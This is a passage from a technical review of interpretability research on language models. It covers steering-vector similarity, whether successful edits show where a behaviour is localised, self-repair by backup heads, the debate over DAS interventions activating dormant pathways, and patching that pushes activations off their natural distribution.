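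Some disagreement is sampling error. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 prompt pairs on 36 datasets. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 pairs, which would give a noisier vector, but noise on this scale could not by itself lower a cosine to 0.32 or −0.54.

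*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) provides better evidence that dissimilar vectors can have similar effects. It compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types moved behaviour the intended way on average, and none was clearly the best. However, steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples, so the similar averages don't show that the vectors are interchangeable.

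The learned vectors also depend on the training method. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods that imitate the effect of a prompt, in this case one that makes a Llama model sycophantic. Methods that steered at every layer learned vectors with low similarity to one another, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those that the prompt produced. These vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the ones that single-layer methods learned. The paper's explanation is that a single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect, while an all-layer method can spread it across layers. If so, an all-layer method's vector at one layer is only part of its intervention and is not quite comparable to a single-layer vector.

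Perpendicular vectors can also share an effect at the same layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) refers to a 2024 experiment that used gradient descent to search a small Qwen model for vectors perpendicular to one that made the model answer in code. Each new vector had to produce activations similar to the original's eight layers later. The search found hundreds, all perpendicular to one another. They were about three times as long as the original, and the ones shortened to its length no longer worked.

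Such a result can arise without any null direction in the strict sense. Let u be a single direction of length 1 that matters for writing code, and let n perpendicular vectors each have a cosine of at least c with u. The squares of the cosines between u and a set of perpendicular vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so nc² ≤ 1, or

n ≤ 1/c².

Ten vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with u, and 800 vectors can each have a cosine of 0.035. The smaller the cosine, the longer a vector has to be to contribute the same amount along u, which fits the greater lengths in the experiment. On this account, all the vectors have a small component along one effective direction, and the rest of each vector matters little. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the later layers are nonlinear and could also produce the same effect from vectors that have nothing in common at the layer where the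 researcher adds them.

Similarity between steering vectors doesn't show that they work, either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports vectors in a Qwen model that had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but no effect on the behaviour they were meant to change. A cosine compares two vectors over all their coordinates, including those that make little difference to the output. It is more useful to compare Jv and Jv′, the vectors' effects on what the network computes next.

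### Different vectors, shared circuits

Many vectors can produce the same behaviour through a single mechanism. If we split the layers after the intervention into an earlier part with Jacobian E and a later part with Jacobian L, then J = LE, and there are two ways for v₀ to have no effect on the output. If Ev₀ = 0, the difference between v and v + v₀ disappears by the end of the earlier part, so a researcher who traced the computation from there on would find one mechanism for both vectors. If Ev₀ is not zero but LEv₀ is, the two vectors produce different activations in the middle of the network and the difference cancels out only later, so they may reach the same output through different computations.

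Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that steering vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90 percent. An overlap that large suggests that the choice of vector can matter little when identifying which components carry the effect. It does not establish that any of the vectors is the direction the network uses on ordinary inputs. Identifying that direction would require assumptions such as sparsity or statistical independence.

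*Small Vectors, Big Effects* describes the opposite case, using vectors trained to reproduce the gains in reasoning that a model makes through reinforcement learning. Vectors at different layers improved performance by similar amounts but seemed to rely on different learned mechanisms, which could not be detected from the scores alone. The changes that early vectors caused at later layers did not line up with the vectors trained at those layers, so the measurements did not support the natural explanation that an early vector turns into the later one as it passes through the network. The effect of steering at the last layer was the least like the others, with a cosine of about 0.21.

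## Many editing sites with the same effect

Researchers who make a model more truthful by changing a few attention heads often conclude that those heads hold its representation of truthfulness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examine how strongly a successful edit supports that conclusion.

The answer depends on how often an edit would have worked somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, a successful edit multiplies the odds that a site holds the behaviour by

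P(success | the site holds it) / P(success | the site does not hold it).

If edits succeed at half of the unrelated sites, the ratio is at most 2. If they succeed at nearly all of them, the ratio is about 1 and the success is almost no evidence. To estimate the denominator, which is the success rate at unrelated sites, researchers must try the best available edit at each site they test, because a poor edit would make that rate look lower than it is.

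### Simple edits at chosen and random heads

Wang and Veitch repeated the set-up of inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for steering models toward truthful answers, on Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish truthful from false answers, kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered each one with a difference-of-means vector.

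Judge models rated the replies for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two. A model that declines to answer every question is truthful but not informative. Wang and Veitch also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

This evidence for localisation is weaker than it looks, because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the choice of vectors. If a head's activations barely separate truthful from false answers, its difference of means is mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because the method gave them bad vectors.

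### A rank-one update as the best edit

To give every site a fair chance, Wang and Veitch trained the edits. Let o be the outputs of one layer's 32 heads, joined into a single vector of 4,096 numbers, and let W be the matrix that carries o into the residual stream. They used a rank-one edit of W in which the added vector has the form Wc:

W′ = W + (Wc)bᵀ, which gives W′o = W(o + (b·o)c).

Like other rank-one edits, this amounts to steering: it adds c to the heads' outputs with strength b·o. The vector c has 32 blocks of 128 numbers, one block per head, so setting a block to zero leaves that head's output unchanged. Gradient descent then finds the best b and c for the heads still being edited.

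The training objective was identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, it minimises the sum over all pairs of

[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ)]²,

where π₀ is the original model's probability and π the edited model's. The expression is zero once the edit has multiplied the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by e^(1/(2τ)). That factor is about 2.7 for τ = 0.5 and 148 for τ = 0.1, the two ends of the range they tried.

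As a benchmark for the best achievable result, they trained the same kind of update in every layer with no restriction on heads. They call this aligning the full model, although it leaves the MLPs untouched. "Optimal" is also a loose term for edits found by gradient descent, since a better one might exist. This matters only for sites where the edit failed, because a good edit at a random site counts against localisation even if a better one exists.

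### Random heads and single heads

With trained edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the full model, and the random sets often did too, even though the same random sets had seemed to have no effect under the simple edits. The large gap between chosen and random heads had come mainly from how the vectors were made.

Because editing 16 heads might give an editor too much freedom, Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits matched the full model, and none of the five heads involved had high probing accuracy.

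Single-head edits succeeded at five of the 24 heads sampled, or 21 percent. If the same rate holds across the model, edits would work at about 210 of its 1,024 heads, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 430. At a 21 percent success rate, a successful single-head edit can multiply the odds of localisation by at most about 4.8, which is weak evidence. For sets of 16 heads, the factor is close to 1, so success provides almost no evidence. Wang and Veitch draw the stronger conclusion that successful edits cannot, by themselves, support a localisation claim.

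The geometry of the residual stream may explain why edits at so many heads have the same effect. A head can write to only 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If those 128 were oriented at random, they would contain on average 1/32 of the squared length of any given direction, so the head could write some vector with a cosine of about √(1/32) ≈ 0.18 with that direction. If that vector were about 5.7 times as long as one pointing exactly along the direction, it would push the stream equally far along it. This would work even if the head held no information about truthfulness, because later layers read the stream it writes to.

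The single-head edits are also not entirely confined to one head. Only c is restricted to a single head, so the edit writes through that head, but its strength can depend, through b, on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

### The remaining advantage on multiple-choice scores

Trained edits at the probe-selected heads still raised one measure, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score, slightly more than edits at random heads did. This score compares the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed answers.

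A model can assign a higher probability to a truthful answer than to a false one and still rarely generate either. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001, the model passes the multiple-choice test but nearly always generates something else. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it generates, but they caution that their results are not rigorous evidence even for that. A more mundane explanation is that the probes learned to separate the dataset's true answers from its false ones, the same answers that the multiple-choice score uses.

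They also point out that "localisation" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, it means that an edit at the site can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves. In the strongest sense, it means that the site is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the strongest sense.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found a similar gap for factual knowledge. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT change MLP layers that causal tracing picked out. To trace "The Space Needle is in the city of", a researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers into the noised run and measures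 how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

A return to 0.462 would mean an effect of 0.5. Averaged over many facts, the effect is largest in the early-to-middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of the 28 layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For many of the 652 facts that Hase and colleagues traced, however, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

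They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the possible rise:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

If an edit raises the probability that the model places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden from 0.02 to 0.90 (invented numbers), the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to rewrite at that layer, although they should have been if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

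The average ROME score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME. The choice of layer explained 75.6 percent of the variance, and tracing explained only 0.2 of the remaining 24.4 percentage points.

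They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt, the task most like tracing. Across all tasks and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 points, on the noised prompts. Restricting the analysis to 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers made no real difference.

Their tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. Tracing measures where the network carries information about a fact, which is a poor guide to where a new fact is easiest to insert. They don't conclude from this that tracing is wrong.

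### Replications and replies

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results and editing success were closely correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33). The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing results and editing success can peak at the same layers on average even if tracing individual facts does not help to edit them.

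Causal tracing may also be too unstable to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Moir* (2026), a recent editing method, still uses tracing to select a block of neighbouring layers.

The best counter-evidence comes from work on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that confining changes to selected parameters makes removal effective. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that the robustness of edits and unlearning varied greatly with the method used to choose the components.

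Such studies usually have no independent record of where the knowledge is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one by training models on the personal details of groups of invented people, letting each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then ran several unlearning methods and measured each one's precision, meaning how well the size or direction of each weight's change distinguished the weights where the knowledge was planted from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best existing method, SimNPO, removed email addresses from the model's answers almost as well as a method that was told the right weights, but its precision was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the other method.

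Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models a little further on other people's details. More of the deleted email addresses came back after SimNPO than after the informed method, though the two were equally resistant for phone numbers and driving licences. So the true location of knowledge can affect whether its erasure lasts, even when the outputs don't show it. However, the researchers had confined this knowledge to certain weights, and ordinary training may spread knowledge more widely.

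Localisation can also save effort without improving the result. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning AI agents on an overseer's corrections, one limited to layers identified by causal tests and one unrestricted. In a Qwen model, the limited version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left the overseer with a slightly larger burden (0.225 against 0.205) but did less damage to behaviour that had needed no correction. Results across five model families were mixed.

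### Two parts that can replace each other

Redundancy can also undermine a test of necessity, which removes the site and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Suppose heads A and B can each raise the logit of "Sincerely" above that of "Cheers" by 2. B reads A's output and adds only what is missing, so if A adds a, B adds 2 − a.

| Heads left in place | A adds | B adds | Margin for "Sincerely" |
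|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone leaves the margin at 2, so a researcher who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the researcher instead removes both heads, restoring either one brings back the whole margin, which suggests that both matter. On ordinary inputs A produces the whole margin and B is dormant, yet A fails the test of necessity and B passes the test of sufficiency. The two heads get identical results on both tests, so the tests can't show which one the network normally uses.

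Removing both heads together exposes the redundancy, but a researcher has to know which pair to remove, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

### Self-repair in language models

Later components often compensate, at least in part, for the loss of an earlier one. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this by comparing an attention head's direct effect with how much the correct token's logit falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit, excluding its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

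Researchers found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head even raised the logit. Some of the repair came from normalisation rather than backup by other components. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this alone replaced about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

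In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When they removed middle layers, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected of causing this compensation.

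The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. When the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads called name movers help produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three reduced Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

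Single ablations can also mislead when no component changes its behaviour. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but in 85.5 percent of those cases, removing any single head left the answer unchanged. Each head still had a small effect on the logits, so measuring the margin as well as the final answer would have revealed its contribution. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

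### Backups and counterweights

A model can compensate for a removed head even without a backup component. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, and the total is 0. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, just as it would if a backup had added 0.7. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the name-mover circuit to two heads that normally counteract the name movers in this way.

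Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of a coupling that was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true and changed an important neuron (or pair of neurons) by degrees instead of deleting it. On their scale, λ = 1 is the neuron's normal value, λ = −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. If later components switched on only after a failure, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. It followed a straight line instead:

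contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later components. It was negative for 52 of these, so their contributions to the answer grew as the neuron's signal weakened. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted those at two other values with a median error of 9 percent of the component's range.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for true-or-false judgements read from a single token. It doesn't rule out backups, because head B in the table is a backup in the ordinary sense and also follows a straight line, 2 − a.

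### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backup components cannot be detected without removing a second component. They construct a network in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one alone has no effect. Any score computed from these measurements in the intact network is therefore the same for both components.

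Gong and colleagues' method first removes a known set of components, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects grow. In the table, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 2, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact network. The method depends on removing the right components first. When they began with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, which is worse than guessing.

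## Interventions that succeed through pathways the network does not normally use

A backup head becomes active when a researcher removes another part of the network. Patching can also activate parts of a network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and this is easier to misread because the output may change exactly as the researcher predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching can have this effect in a network with only three hidden units.

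### A copying network with three hidden units

The network takes in a number x, computes the activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input just as h₃ does, but it is disconnected from the output because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ has the largest output weight but is dormant, meaning that it equals 0 on every input.

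Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If b and s are the two activations, patching along a direction u of length 1 gives

h′ = b + [u·(s − b)]u,

which is the DAS swap for a single direction.

| Patched direction | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

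Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing, yet patching along their sum works as well as patching h₃. In the last row u is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) and s − b is (4, 0, 4), so u·(s − b) is 4/√2, and the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The difference between the inputs comes entirely from h₁. Because u slants towards h₂, half of that difference ends up in h₂, which has an output weight of 2. The output therefore rises by 4. The same happens for any base x and source x′:

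y = 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

A researcher who proposed that the sum of h₁ and h₂ stores the input would get an IIA of 100 percent. But after the intervention, h₃, which copies the input in every ordinary run, still has its old value of 1, and the whole effect goes through a unit that is otherwise always zero.

### An MLP layer in GPT-2 small

We can read h₁ and h₂ as the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, and h₃ as the residual stream that runs past it. Patching the whole MLP then means copying h₁ and h₂ together, which gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, whereas patching a single direction inside the MLP changes it to 5.

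Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name was the first or second name in the sentence. Name mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, and the earlier work had found no significant contribution from it.

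The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the space of that MLP's 3,072 hidden activations, aiming to make the model answer as if the two names had swapped places. They learned a second direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, and tested both on names, objects and a sentence template not used in training. They measured the percentage of Mary's logit lead over John that a patch removes. At 100 percent the lead is gone, and above that the model on average prefers John.

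| Patch | In the MLP of layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP removed almost half of Mary's lead, but patching the entire MLP, which contains that direction, increased the lead by 8 percent. At both sites, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) attribute this excess largely to the training objective.

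The MLP converts its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream. This map has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it have exactly no effect downstream. The learned direction had a component of length 0.65 inside the null space and one of length 0.75 outside it, which is close to the even mixture the theory predicts. If a direction makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the change along the dormant part is proportional to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. The null-space component corresponds to h₁ and the other component to h₂, and the null-space component also distinguished the two name orders much better.

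In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction lost little of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the three main name movers cannot read. They used these heads as a stand-in for all later heads, because at least one later head can read any given direction there. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. Everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through the residual stream, so nothing can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there rather than inside MLPs.

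Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned something about names. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers of similar size, learned a direction in the random layer, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This removed even more of Mary's lead than the original direction had. A random layer still receives information about name order from the residual stream and can still write in almost any direction, so the effect seems to depend on the layer's position rather than on what it learned in training.

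The same reasoning applies to any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. It could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts at layers where tracing did not locate them. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to changing activations along one direction. Deleting that direction's null-space part reduced the rewrite score to below 0.001. Such an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

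### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), most of whom had worked on DAS, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as discoveries about distributed representations, in which many neurons jointly carry a piece of information.

Their opening argument applies the null-space test to the copying network. The supposedly good direction, h₃, or (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the input changes from 1 to 5 and the patch uses only the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. So h₃ loses 80 percent of its effect and fails the test.

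This number depends on how the remainder is scaled. The remainder has a length of only about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which amounts to stretching it back to length 1, and the output is then 5. The reply says in a footnote that such rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion. However, the sum of h₁ and h₂ then also scores 5. With a single output, only one line is orthogonal to the null space, so every direction that affects the output has the same remainder once rescaled. The counterexample therefore fails as stated, but the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, which was the one used to introduce the problem. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish between more directions there.

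Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on scaling. A layer's activations vary with the input, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a null-space component. Ordinary neuron patching also copies such components, and researchers do not call its results illusory for that reason.

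Then there is the question of what the three units are really doing. In one set of rotated coordinates, the copying network computes

x − x + x.

The patch along the sum of h₁ and h₂ changes only the first x, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Seen this way, the patch acts on a genuine copy of the input, whose effect another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues give a similar redescription by rotating the network so that the sum becomes the working unit and the other two coordinates become a disconnected unit and a dormant one. The two descriptions give the same output for every input, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

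If both descriptions are correct, a direction that changes the output is informative even when the network doesn't normally rely on it. It shows how the later layers would respond to a state they rarely or never receive, which matters to anyone who wants to control or edit the model. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. They also use DAS to show that GPT-2 spreads information about name order across many attention heads. Using DAS to control the name order in layer 8 gave an IIA of 0 percent with any single head's output, less than 20 percent with the two most important heads together, and about 48 percent with the complete attention output.

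Their remaining criticisms concern the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task more than 90 percent of the time, and they consider this a failure to find anything. Their own direction in the residual stream had an IIA of 70 percent. They add that a patch can remove a large share of Mary's lead without changing the model's behaviour. If a patch lowers Mary's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of her lead, but the model still answers "Mary".

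In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to swap facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that they also tested each direction on the same pair. Such a direction only has to support the algorithm "return the source's answer", and many uninteresting directions will do that.

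The objection to the factual-recall experiment seems right, but the one about low accuracy is weaker. The name-order signal comes from four heads, so changing one component may shift the answer a long way without flipping it, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such shifts together would flip it. In any case, the argument for a dormant pathway doesn't require the answer to flip. It depends on the contrast between intervening on the direction and intervening on the whole layer that contains it, and on the effect disappearing when the null-space part is removed.

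### What the two sides still dispute

Both papers predict that such directions will be common inside MLP layers, but they disagree about whether the parts of a transformer are the right units for an explanation. Patching the whole MLP does almost nothing, so someone who treats it as a unit will conclude that it plays no role in the task. Someone who allows any direction as a unit can instead say that the MLP contains two representations of name order that normally cancel.

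Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation and cannot rule out cancellation in any particular layer. But they find it implausible that strong signals cancel almost exactly in *every* MLP on the route between two communicating heads. The random-weights experiment supports them, since a layer with random weights has learned no representations that could cancel. But the experiment does not bear on the claim that the information is present in the layer and that later layers would respond to it. The disagreement is therefore partly about which claim a successful patch should support. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

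### Patching leaves the natural distribution

The patched activation in the copying network was (3, 2, 1), which the network can never produce on its own because every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x). Grant and colleagues show that patching part of an activation normally has this result.

Suppose that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (0, 1) gives (1, 1). This point is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, well outside the disc, even though each coordinate on its own has an ordinary value. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this, because every combination of permitted coordinates in such a box is itself permitted. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, cannot help with a disc, because rotation leaves a disc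 unchanged. Whole-state patching avoids the problem at the patched site because it installs an activation that the network produced, but that activation may still fit poorly with the rest of the run.

They also measured the departures in language models for mean-difference patching, DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

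### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An intervention that moves a representation off its natural distribution can be harmless. This is true of any change in the null space of everything downstream, and of some changes outside it. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and its natural values are about 1 on short texts and 3 on long ones. Copying a 1 into the representation of a long text creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

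Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim that the researcher wants to make, typically by activating a hidden pathway (their term for a dormant one). They construct an example with four input coordinates and three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher adds it to the B activations to switch them to class A.

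| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

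The intervention succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works entirely through u₃, which is zero on every natural input of either class. Anyone looking only at the predicted class would conclude that the vector carries the information the network normally uses to distinguish A from B.

Grant and colleagues suggest a safeguard, which is to move the altered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the prediction returns to B. They take this change as confirmation that divergence drove the original effect. But the second case has the same nearest point and also loses its effect, even though it used only u₁, which class A normally uses. Losing an effect under this projection therefore doesn't prove that a hidden pathway produced it.

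A divergence can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the example with a third class, C, and a number c supplied by the context:

score A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, score B = 0.25, score C = u₃ + c − 1.

The network outputs the option with the highest score, and chooses A if A and B tie. In the first altered case u₃ is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A at c = 0.5, as the researcher intended, but C at c = 1. Natural activations lead to C only when c is above 1.25, so the intervention has made the network more sensitive to its context. An experiment run only at c = 0.5 would miss this, and ruling out such a change would require testing every context.

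### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

One way to reduce the risk is to change how DAS learns. Ordinary DAS rewards only the right output, and any activation that produces it will do. Grant and colleagues add a second term, the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patched activation should represent "first number 3, second number 8". They collect natural activations from inputs where the algorithm's variables have exactly those values, and average them to get a target vector t. For a patched activation h′, the added loss is

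½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t),

so DAS pays a penalty when h′ is far from the target or points in another direction. A weight sets how much this counts against getting the output right.

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small weights on the loss reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. A second version of the loss acts only on the subspaces tied to the algorithm's variables. In a small artificial network with ten classes, training with this version alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was almost 100 percent in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across runs, higher divergence in training was associated with lower accuracy on those classes and accounted for 73 percent of the variation in that accuracy.

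The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, and these may be scarce. It also penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence. A small divergence in the wrong direction can still activate a hidden pathway, so Grant and colleagues claim only that the loss lowers the risk. They leave open how to tell which divergences are pernicious.

### Planting pathways in language models

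In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions used the natural route, so there are no known answers to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used an agreement task, in which the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and a gender task, in which it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

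A planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP at the final token and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − threshold).

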